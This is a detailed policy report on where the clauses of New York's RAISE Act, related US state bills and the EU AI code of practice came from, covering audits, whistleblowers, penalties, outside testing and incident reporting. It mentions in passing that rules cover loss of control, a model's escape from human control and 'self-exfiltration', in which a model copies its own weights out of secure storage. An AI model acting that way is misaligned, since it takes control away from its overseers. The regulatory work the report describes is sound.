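MIT Technology Review saw an unpublished draft of the RAISE Act shortly before Trump took office in January 2025. Its article, which Government Technology reprinted as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, quotes Bores saying he had focused on the criticism of SB 1047 and made many changes where he thought that criticism was in good faith. The draft dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, Board of Frontier Models and public computing cluster, but kept its safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protection.

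The text Bores published in March was still clearly based on SB 1047. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) notes that the text used the California bill's two thresholds for a covered model, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Like SB 1047, it required a "safety and security protocol", banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. A model that acted without a user's request could trigger a report under either bill.

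The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced, also took its penalties from SB 1047, halving the percentages of computing cost. But it applied them to the total cost for all the developer's frontier models, so a company with several could have owed more in New York than under the California bill.

The verdicts on the origins of these clauses are the same as for California. Bores brought the clauses to New York by copying them from SB 1047, which doesn't show who first thought of them.

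The threshold of 100 casualties in California's SB 53 may have come from New York. The RAISE Act draft that MIT Technology Review saw defined a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 had used "mass casualties" and $500 million. Some weeks after that draft, Wiener filled in his placeholder bill, SB 53, and it also had a threshold of 100 casualties. Alternatively, both offices may have got the figure from the same adviser.

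The March text also contained a clause on knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS thinks the clause was probably a response to DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. SB 1047 has no similar clause, and no safety group is known to have publicly proposed one before the March text, so the clause's origin is undetermined.

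In his memo on the bill, Bores listed four things AI companies should do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. He wrote that the bill was only meant to reduce the chance that AI "kills us all". By the time of the vote, the bill no longer included two of the four measures.

### The audits and whistleblower protection

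The introduced bill required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting on the day the law took effect or 90 days after the developer first qualified. It gave the auditor access to unredacted documents. It also required the developer to publish the audit report, with redactions, and let the Attorney General read the full version.

New York gives each amended version of a bill a new letter. Open States dates the Senate's "A" print to 3 June and its "B" print to 9 June. The B print passed, and the New York State Senate's copy of it contains neither an audit requirement nor a section on employees.

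Others continued to report that the bill required audits, although the version that passed did not. After the bill passed, eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among its duties. In July, staff of the California State Assembly's privacy committee cited New York as a precedent when they added audits to SB 53, and linked to the A print. If they read that print, the audits were still in the bill on 3 June and were removed within the next six days. But they may have relied on an older summary, so this dating is tentative.

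CSIS attributes the removal in New York to fierce opposition but does not name the opponents. The opposition most likely came from developers, since Bores was collecting redlines from them that spring. The removal counts as "begun elsewhere", probably with AI companies, though the evidence is weaker than for the equivalent cut in California.

The whistleblower section would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks, even if their employer had broken no law. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described it as part of the bill on 12 May, so it was removed between then and 9 June. According to MultiState, Bores later said it was removed because his office believed that the New York Labor Law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct.

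That reason is more convincing in New York than it would have been in California, because Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects workers who report an activity that poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. CSIS still called the removal a missed opportunity. Companies may also have asked for it, but Bores's explanation is the only direct evidence, so this report classifies the removal as "begun elsewhere" and attributes it to Bores.

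### Smaller changes before the June vote

Several other amendments narrowed the bill. The March text covered harm by a model acting with "limited human intervention", and an amendment changed this to "no meaningful human intervention". The March text also held a developer responsible for harm that another person inflicted if the developer had made this substantially easier or more likely. The June text required that the developer's conduct be a substantial factor, that the other person's actions be reasonably foreseeable, and that reasonable precautions could have prevented the harm.

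Legislators removed a requirement that companies publish a safety protocol before training their first covered model. They also removed a section that would have let courts disregard corporate structures designed to avoid liability.

These look like suggestions from company lawyers, and Bores says developers sent him many. But no published redline links any of them to a particular company, so their sources are undetermined.

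The new penalties of $10 million and $30 million were lower than under the March formula for developers that had spent more than $200 million training frontier models, and higher for those that had spent less. Under the March formula, a company that had spent $1 billion would have faced maximums of $50 million and $150 million, and one that had spent $100 million would have faced $5 million and $15 million. The June figures also match SB 1047's percentages when applied to a model that cost $100 million, the minimum for coverage under that bill. Bores may have derived them that way, but round numbers are common, so the match could be a coincidence.

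### Hochul's redline

Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill, and industry lobbied in the meantime. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry campaign group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in the state that year.

The legislature delivered the bill to Hochul on 9 December. She returned a redline the same day, according to the dates in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. Lapowsky broke the story for Transformer in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. Two people who had reviewed the redline told her that it replaced the entire bill with SB 53's language, with minimal changes. Axios' sources described a nearly verbatim copy, and City & State later reported the same. The sources were anonymous and may have been the same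 people in all three reports, so the reports may not be independent.

The law that followed is better evidence. SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches all of the following", and New York's law requires one that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles all of the following". The ten items that follow cover the same subjects in the same order in both laws. The legislative findings also match. New York's legislature declared that AI could bring advances in "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a benefit that a California drafter was more likely to think of than a New York one.

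According to Lapowsky, the redline removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the clause on distilled models. It applied the main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million, regardless of how much they had spent on computing. It also limited incident reports mostly to cases where harm had already occurred and cut the maximum fine to $1 million.

One of Lapowsky's sources complained that removing the distillation clause had "let China off the hook". That probably overstates what the clause would have done. Under the June text, a distilled model counted as a frontier model if its final training run cost more than $5 million, and DeepSeek-R1 reportedly cost about $6 million. But the law would have covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on final training runs for frontier models. DeepSeek would have needed about 17 models as expensive as R1 to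 reach that total, unless its real costs were much higher than reported.

The change from computing costs to revenue was probably more important. City & State pointed out that AI developers can raise billions from investors while earning very little. The June bill would have required such a company to publish a safety protocol, but the new law requires no framework until the company's revenue passes $500 million.

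### Why Hochul chose California's text

Axios reported that AI companies and start-ups had been urging major changes to the RAISE Act and suggesting that it match SB 53 more closely. The redline made major changes and brought the bill closer to SB 53. The same week, Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, began running ads against Bores's campaign for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the committee had scared Hochul.

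Bores, on the other side, had also recently raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign at a fundraiser. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said donations did not affect government decisions.

The redline also went further than New York's own tech lobby had asked. Lapowsky's sources said the trade group Tech:NYC had indicated in negotiations that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's. If Hochul had simply been following local industry, she would probably have kept those passages. Her choice fits better with the national developers' wish for one set of rules. It also fits her public explanation, quoted in Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, that the law created a "unified benchmark" among the leading tech states. Trump was about to sign an order against state AI laws, so copying a text that some people had already suggested as a national standard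 may also have seemed safer.

In a May 2025 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, Bores described an earlier bill on employees' rights to their own inventions. He had copied its text exactly from a California law. The tech industry supported the bill, even though it limited companies, because it meant no additional work. The large developers had the same reason to prefer SB 53's text in New York, since they already had to comply with it in California.

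The decision to replace the text therefore counts as "begun elsewhere", in this case with the governor's office and AI companies. A published email or letter from a developer proposing a complete replacement would show who had the idea first.

### What the sponsors recovered

City & State reported that Hochul at first treated the redline as her best offer and that the two sides reached a stalemate. By 19 December, the legislators had won several changes to it.

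New York replaced SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents with the 72-hour deadline from the June bill. It also restored the June bill's rule that the 72 hours start once a developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Both provisions are also in the March text.

The sponsors got the reporting deadline back, but not the June bill's definition of an incident. The final law uses California's definition, under which the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Under the June text, developers would have had to report a theft if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers will have to report the same narrow set of events in New York as in California, but faster.

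The replacement text sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation, the same as SB 53's maximum, and $3 million for repeat violations. The June bill, the March bill and SB 1047 also set the penalty for repeat violations at three times the penalty for a first. So the sponsors seem to have kept their penalty structure but accepted amounts 90% lower than those in the June bill.

The sponsors made the framework duty stricter by getting the words "in detail" and "handles" into it. The June bill had already required developers to describe their testing procedure in detail, so part of this change restored earlier wording. How much the change matters will depend on how the state interprets it. A company could comply with California's wording by describing its general approach to a risk, while New York's wording gives an official better grounds to ask for specifics.

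A new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports, write regulations and publish an annual report starting in 2028. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with it every two years, naming their main owners and three contacts, and must share the cost of running the office. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day.

In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors presented the office as one of their gains. Neither the March nor the June text contained one, and the early draft had avoided creating a new government body, so the office must have been added during the December negotiations or shortly afterwards. Its origin is unclear. Gounardes and Bores could have proposed it to compensate for other losses, but the funding model could equally have come from Hochul's side, since the department answers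 to the governor and already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them.

Under the June bill, developers would have reported incidents to the elected Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. They now report to the new office instead. The office only has to consider passing reports to the Attorney General, who still enforces the law in court. California had made a similar change to SB 53 three months earlier.

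New York's office is stronger than its Californian counterparts in one respect. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that the New York office can write rules, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. The New York office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements, such as requiring more information after an incident. It probably could not use this power to restore the release ban, because the ban limited conduct and was not a reporting duty.

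Some less prominent clauses from the June bill also survived. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which could help it in court if a company argues that the state is regulating business elsewhere. It exempts academic research at accredited universities, and it lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. SB 53 has no equivalent clauses.

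### What the rewrite added

Press reports described the new text as weaker, and in the most important respect it was, because it dropped the release ban. But parts of SB 53 were stricter than the June bill. The Future of Privacy Forum judged the replacement framework more prescriptive about governance and mitigation than the June version's safety protocol. The rewrite lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. It required developers to publish a transparency report with each new model, define capability thresholds and assess the risks of using models internally. It also added a model's escape from human control to the list of catastrophic risks.

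SB 53's requirement to warn of imminent danger within 24 hours began as a response to New York's 72-hour rule. The redline added this requirement to the RAISE Act, and the legislature enacted both rules.

New York's law also includes the concessions that companies had won in Sacramento. It has the $500 million revenue threshold, the exemption for publicly available information and the good-faith defence for false statements. It also has the clause letting the state accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, which probably goes back to OpenAI's letter to Newsom. Nobody had to ask for these again in New York, because they were already in the text that Hochul copied. But the law leaves out SB 53's whistleblower protection, its ban on local AI rules and CalCompute.

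### Who can claim credit for the final text

Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. A computer comparison of SB 53 and New York's law would find long identical passages, and someone who saw only that result might conclude that these groups got New York to adopt their bill.

There is no public evidence that any safety group asked Hochul to use the text of California's SB 53. In December 2025 Encode was publicly backing the June version of the RAISE Act, which the redline crossed out. AI companies preferred the California wording. Andrews reported that after Hochul signed, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed having similar laws in two large states.

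Copying the clauses does not change where they originated, so the conclusion about capability thresholds in California's law also applies here. But it was Hochul and the companies that had asked her for a closer match to that law who influenced the choice between the two New York texts. A safety group can fairly say that its ideas are in the law, but it would be misleading to present this as a victory for its lobbying in Albany.

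The success of SB 53 may have made a stronger New York law less likely. One of Lapowsky's sources said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that Hochul's proposal would make it the ceiling. Hochul could already veto the RAISE Act or negotiate over its clauses. After September 2025, she could also replace the whole bill with SB 53's text, which another Democratic governor had signed and Anthropic had endorsed.

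On the other hand, without SB 53 Hochul might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. In that case, the Californian sponsors helped New York get a modest law by providing a model for one. The outcome alone does not show which effect was larger, but records of what Hochul intended before SB 53 passed would help.

Senator Scott Wiener's office says New York "built on SB 53", which is true of the 2026 text. But the New York legislature passed its own bill nearly a month before Wiener added safety protocols and incident reports to SB 53.

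| Clause or change | Where it came from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Framework with capability thresholds | METR's proposal, through SB 53 and Hochul's redline | Proposed by a safety group and written by others |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | SB 1047, through the June bill | Undetermined |
| "In detail" and "handles" | New York legislators | Begun elsewhere |
| Higher penalty for repeat violations | SB 1047's ratio, with a new amount | Undetermined |
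| Oversight office, registration and fees | The governor's negotiations with legislators | Undetermined |
| 24-hour notice of imminent danger | California's Assembly committee, through SB 53 | Begun elsewhere |
| Audits removed | Probably AI companies | Begun elsewhere |
| Whistleblower section removed | Bores, citing the Labor Law | Begun elsewhere |
| Release ban removed | Hochul's redline | Begun elsewhere |
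| Computing-cost test replaced by revenue | AI companies and investors in California, through Hochul's redline | Begun elsewhere |

### Illinois, Massachusetts and Michigan

SB 53's approach has spread beyond New York. CSIS compared three other state bills with SB 53 and found that Massachusetts S. 2630 follows it most closely. The two share the $500 million revenue threshold, the casualty figure of 50, and deadlines of 15 days for ordinary incident reports and 24 hours for emergencies, and both leave outside assessment optional.

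Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. It has the same casualty figure and reporting deadlines, but it also requires third-party audits, which both California and New York had considered and dropped. Wiener's office called it the first law in the country to require safety auditors. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute had urged California legislators to require such audits, but it is not clear whether the institute or any other safety group asked for them in Illinois.

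Michigan's HB 4668 has more in common with the RAISE Act as Bores first wrote it. It would cover developers that had spent more than $5 million on a model and more than $100 million in total over the previous year, the same amounts as in New York's March 2025 bill. The Michigan bill would also require audits. CSIS compared the bills' requirements, not their wording, so these similarities show shared ideas and numbers but not who copied whom. As of June 2026, the Michigan bill was not close to passing.

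## The EU code of practice: who drafted it and how its safety chapter changed

The EU code of practice names its drafters, which makes it easier to trace than the American laws. Its safety and security chapter lists nine, including Markus Anderljung, who worked at the safety group GovAI. The drafters published three drafts before the final text. In the second, they explained many of their changes and sometimes noted whether AI companies or other participants had asked for them, but they did not name the organisations.

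### What the AI Act asked for

The EU AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, deals with general-purpose models in a few short articles. Article 53 requires every provider to document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

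The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on them.

These articles do not explain how a company should test a model, how much risk is acceptable or how quickly to report an incident. *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Lacourt, 2024) explains that Article 56 left such details to codes of practice, which the AI Office, part of the European Commission, had to encourage and facilitate. The first code was due by 2 May 2025. If none was ready by August, the Commission could write common rules itself. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as an aid to compliance while other bodies develop technical standards.

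The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use, such as screening job applicants, and did not cover general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute argued from 2021 that this would leave out the most capable systems. Large technology companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. EU governments added general-purpose AI to their version of the law in 2022, and ChatGPT's release that November made the subject hard to avoid. In April 2023 a group of researchers, many more worried about discrimination and corporate power than about catastrophe, also urged the EU not to exempt these models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules until shortly before the final deal that December. By then the institute had so many allies that its own effect is hard to isolate.

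### Who held the pen

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the chairs wrote that the office selected them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. The office also gave them legal advice, so Commission lawyers could shape the wording.

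Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, including observers and representatives of EU governments, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They could comment in writing and attend working group meetings. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

| Text | Published | Deadline for comments | Written submissions |
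|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | Summer 2024 | September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Not stated in the drafts |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

The submission counts come from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the chairs had three weeks to read the comments and publish a second. The chairs warned that if a passage had not changed, they might not have dealt with it yet. A request left out of the December draft may therefore have been adopted in March without anyone repeating it.

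The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) lists the participants as model providers, smaller companies, academics, "AI safety experts", rightsholders and civil society organisations, but does not give the number in each category. It lists safety experts separately from civil society, and the two groups turned out to have different priorities.

Several of the people who drafted the safety chapter had links to the AI safety movement. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the governance group, which dealt with outside testing, incident reports and whistleblowers. Bengio had signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and supported SB 1047. Daniel Privitera, one of his vice-chairs, had founded the KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Two other vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl, had worked on AI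 safety for the British government. Schaake, by contrast, was a former member of the European Parliament best known for her work on technology and democracy.

The origin scale was not designed for clauses that an employee of a safety group, such as GovAI, writes as an independent expert. This report treats the chairs and vice-chairs as an expert panel, as it did California's Working Group, and looks for an earlier source for each idea. Counting Anderljung as GovAI's representative could move some of the governance measures to "drafted by a safety group", but nobody has published a record of which sentences he wrote.

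### Six measures in four texts

| Measure | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every company must assess | Six, including discrimination | Five, including discrimination | Four, without discrimination | The same four |
| Safety framework | Required | Required, with levels of unacceptable risk | Required | Required, with measurable levels based on capabilities |
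| Outside testing before release | Required | Required only for some risks | Required unless the model is safe enough | Required, with two exceptions |
| Incident reporting | Required, with near misses mentioned | Required, with near misses optional | Required throughout a model's life | Required, usually within 2 to 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | A separate measure | A separate commitment, with detailed procedures | A separate commitment, reduced to non-retaliation and an annual notice | Examples in a measure on company culture |
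| Model reports | At several stages, and published | Due at release, and published with redactions | Due for each model released, and published where necessary | Due at release, with a summary published where necessary |

About as many measures grew stricter as grew weaker, so the drafts do not support the simple account that companies weakened the code. But two of the changes that weakened the code, on whistleblowers and publication, limit what people outside a company can learn about it.

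### Safety frameworks and the duty to stop

The AI Act doesn't mention safety frameworks. The code's drafters chose them as the way companies would show that they were assessing and reducing risk, as Article 55 requires. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) suggested "if-then" requirements, under which a model found to have a certain capability would need certain safeguards. Such requirements are the core of METR's 2023 proposal.

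The second draft also drew on the commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul. It asked companies to disclose whether governments or other outsiders had a say in decisions about dangerous models, and cited the specific paragraph of the Seoul text as the precedent. Siméon Campos, a safety advocate who has criticised companies' own policies, made the same connection in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the final text. He said the code's frameworks were what companies called responsible scaling policies or preparedness frameworks.

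The second draft let companies define their risk levels in several ways, including by a model's capabilities, the harm they expected or how many people would use it. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires levels based on capabilities, to which a company may add other metrics. This requirement is closer to METR's proposal than to the Seoul commitments, so METR or another safety group may have argued for the change. But most companies with a framework already used capability thresholds and could have wanted it too.

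Under the final code, a company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If it has not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary hold back or withdraw the model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such duty. Under the code, each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk, but it must justify it to the AI Office and allow a margin for error.

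The framework and the duty to stop both count as "proposed by a safety group and written by others", since both ideas were in METR's proposal.

One part of the framework came from RAND. The third draft required companies to protect unreleased model weights to at least "RAND SL3", a security level from a 2024 RAND report. The final text no longer names that level and lets each company choose its own security goal, but it keeps RAND's description of the threat. The goal must cover attacks by "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. RAND's report described one of its classes of attacker in nearly the same words, with the budget in dollars.

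### The dispute over fundamental rights

The list of risks caused the most public argument, because a company must assess every risk on the compulsory list but has more freedom with others. The first draft listed six types:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

In the second draft, the chairs made automated research part of "loss of human oversight" and kept discrimination as a systemic risk only if it was both large-scale and illegal. They also wrote a second list of risks that companies had to consider but did not have to treat as systemic. This list included invasions of privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

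The third draft, in March, took discrimination off the compulsory list and made the second list optional. Child sexual abuse material had not been on the second draft's compulsory list. Companies would only have promised to consider it, and the third draft removed that promise. Critics often described the changes as a demotion of both fundamental rights and child safety, but of the two risks, only discrimination had been compulsory.

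Civil society groups signed a letter against the change. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also wrote to the Commission, objecting that the code was narrowing a law they had passed. Gaia Marcus directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the effects of AI on society. She responded that the code should properly reflect the interests of people who use AI products or are subject to them.

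Both sides could find support in the Act, whether they wanted to leave discrimination out or keep it in. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Biased decisions don't obviously qualify, since much simpler systems make them too. But recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, mentions harmful bias and discrimination alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

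In the final code the compulsory list still has four risks, which are now called "specified systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The rights groups got part of what they wanted. When companies look for further risks, they must now draw on a longer list of examples, including discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and harm to democratic processes. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also distinguishes this broader search from the four risks that need particular attention.

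The two lists are still treated very differently. A company can examine discrimination and conclude that it is not a systemic risk because it is not specific to the model's advanced capabilities, but the company cannot do the same with cyberattacks, one of the four specified risks. For those four, it must also define measurable risk levels, whereas for other risks it can use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

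People who worried mainly about catastrophic risks could be happy with this result. Campos called the code's lists of dangerous capabilities and tendencies "pretty state-of-the-art" and noted that companies had to manage the four main risks by default. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* likewise presents the four risks as an advance on what companies were already doing. Neither opposed protecting fundamental rights. But the same list of risks had disappointed many rights groups, so the final code was a mixed result for civil society.

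Safety groups or companies may have asked for a shorter list, or Commission lawyers may have advised it. The AI Office added a note to the second draft saying that the list might belong in the office's own guidelines, because systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers. So the office was already paying close attention to the legal definition three months before discrimination came off the list. The origin of the four risks is "begun elsewhere", since recital 110 or the Act's other recitals on misuse cover most of them. It is undetermined who had discrimination removed.

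### Outside testing before release

The first draft required companies to arrange "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or other suitable evaluators. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* called this a new feature and noted that the Act did not require such tests. Recital 114 of the Act mentions independent external testing but also allows internal testing.

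The chairs gave a fuller account of the reaction to this measure than to any other. Some participants wanted testing to be voluntary. Providers in particular said that there were still few qualified testers, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could become a system of government approval. Other participants wanted stricter rules and insisted that testing be compulsory and take place before release.

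The second draft was a compromise that conceded a lot to the companies. A company needed outside testers for a given risk only if it could not show that its model was no more dangerous than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. It could disagree with the testers' conclusions as long as it explained why. The chairs also made clear that the results were due when the model went on sale, so nobody had to approve them first.

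In the third draft, outside assessment became the rule again. Companies had to obtain one before release unless the model counted as sufficiently safe. The final code keeps this approach and makes two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, with regard to the risk in question, as one that has already met the code's conditions for a "safe reference model".
- The company cannot find a qualified tester, despite starting early and, for example, holding a public call for 20 business days.

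A company that uses the second exception must treat the missing test as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This partly closes the loophole, because a failed search makes a release harder to justify.

The final text is also more specific about what testers should get: enough computing power, information about the model and, where appropriate, a version with few safeguards. It gives 20 business days as enough time for most tests. But it is narrower than the third draft in one respect. The third draft asked for outside assessments of systemic risk that included tests of the model. The final measure requires only the tests, so no outsider has to judge whether the company's overall case for release is convincing.

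Anderljung had been recommending outside scrutiny of frontier models since *Frontier AI Regulation* in 2023, and he helped lead the group responsible for this measure, so he may well have prompted its return to the stricter approach. But the chairs said "other stakeholders" had also pressed for it, and Schaake or the third vice-chair, Anka Reuel, could have favoured it too.

The idea of outside testing counts as "begun elsewhere", because the chairs said their version followed from recital 114 and the companies had already promised outside tests at the White House in 2023. The stricter rule is undetermined. It comes close to "defended by a safety group", since providers opposed it and other participants resisted them, apparently successfully. But that verdict requires evidence that safety groups were among those participants and that the chairs listened to them.

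After releasing a model, companies must give independent evaluators free access to it and may not punish them for good-faith research. Companies can normally delay publishing the findings by no more than 30 business days, whereas the second draft had suggested 60 days. Academics including Rishi Bommasani had asked AI companies for this kind of "safe harbour" in an open letter in March 2024. The chairs wrote that few participants had objected to the measure. The measure counts as "begun elsewhere", with academic researchers as the source.

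### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 55 already required companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", so the code only had to fill in the details. Participants liked the reporting measure in the first draft but asked what counted as serious. That draft also mentioned near misses in one place but not in another, and the chairs made reporting them optional in the second draft.

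The final code sets four deadlines for a first report. The right-hand column compares them with Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring.

| Type of incident | Deadline in the code | Deadline in Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | None |
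| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

Three of the four time limits match the Act's exactly, so the drafters almost certainly took them from the Act. SB 53 also has a 15-day limit, but the Act came first.

The five-day deadline covers both theft by outsiders and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. Safety researchers have worried about self-exfiltration for years. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so the drafters went beyond the Act here. No published explanation identifies a source for the clause, so its origin is undetermined. SB 53's rule on stolen weights is much narrower.

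Rights groups also gained something in this measure, although it got much less attention than the list of risks. Under the second draft, companies were to concentrate on the incidents easiest to identify, and its examples left out breaches of fundamental-rights law. The final text sets a separate deadline for those breaches. The Act's definition already included them, so the drafters may have restored them for consistency rather than in response to a complaint.

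### What happened to whistleblowers

Whistleblower protection was a separate measure in the first three drafts. Several participants asked the chairs to repeat the main duties from the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, and the second draft did so at length. That draft would have required companies with more than 50 employees to have confidential channels for complaints. An impartial person would have had to acknowledge each report within seven days and respond within three months.

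The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cut all this to two promises. A company would not retaliate against workers who told the authorities about systemic risks, and it would remind workers once a year of any AI Office mailbox for such reports.

By July 2025, the code no longer had a separate commitment on protecting whistleblowers. Companies must instead promote a "healthy risk culture", and the final text gives seven examples of what this might look like. These include not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities and informing workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy.

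The directive still applies, so people who report breaches of the AI Act have legal protection whatever the code contains. But the code weakened the promise to protect people who report a serious danger that breaks no law. The "Right to Warn" letter was about this gap.

The change may have an innocent explanation. Article 56 provides for codes that detail the duties in Articles 53 and 55, but whistleblowing appears in Article 87, so a lawyer might have advised the drafters that they had no mandate for a full commitment on it. Companies may also have objected, as they did in California. The clause came from the EU directive, so its origin is "begun elsewhere". The reason for the cut is undetermined.

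### Reports to the AI Office

Under the first draft, companies would write safety and security reports at several points in a model's life, and decisions about its release could be based on them. According to the law firm RPC's summary, *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, the reports should also be public.

The second draft made three concessions. Companies no longer had to send the AI Office the same report they had used for their own decisions, a rule that critics had argued would make legal departments cautious about letting staff study risks at all. The report was due at release, not before, because providers feared that an earlier deadline would imply a need for approval. Finally, after providers complained that publishing reports was burdensome and went beyond the Act, the chairs let companies remove more commercial information and publish a model card or similar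 document instead.

The chairs attributed the last two concessions directly to providers. This is some of the best evidence of company influence on the code, because the chairs made the changes themselves and gave the reason shortly afterwards.

In later versions the public continued to lose access while the regulator gained it. Under the final code, a company has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Its unredacted report to the AI Office, however, must contain:

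- a detailed argument for why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would fail
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- reports by outside testers, where available
- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

For its most capable models, a company must normally update the report every six months. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version.

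The second draft also required a report before a company used a model internally, but the final code requires it before the model goes on the market. A company must still assess risks during development, but it could use a powerful model in its own research for some time before sending the AI Office a full report. SB 53 is stricter about internal use, since it requires regular summaries of the risks.

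The report itself counts as "begun elsewhere" because it builds on the Act's requirement for technical documentation and on the model cards that companies already published. The limits on publication also count as "begun elsewhere" because they came from AI companies.

### Did companies have privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl argued in April 2025 that model providers had weakened the code, helped by their access to the chairs. Their main evidence was that providers met the chairs in separate workshops, while most other participants had to make their points in large meetings and written surveys.

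The Commission was open about the workshops. In its notice on the third draft, it said that all participants could join the working groups and that providers and national governments would have dedicated workshops. The chairs also planned to invite civil society organisations and companies that build on other firms' models to additional sessions. That offer came in March, when the chairs had already written three of the four versions of the code.

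Consulting providers separately made practical sense because the code was voluntary and would have achieved little if the main developers had refused to sign it. They could also tell the chairs things about testing and security that nobody else could. But being able to withhold their signatures gave them leverage that other participants, such as rights groups, lacked.

The second draft gives some support to the claim of company influence. In at least four notes, on outside testing, publication, the timing of model reports and estimates of computing power, the chairs mentioned concerns from providers, and each time they changed or clarified the text in the providers' favour. This doesn't show that the workshops caused the changes, because providers could have raised the same points in the survey, and the chairs did not record where they had heard them.

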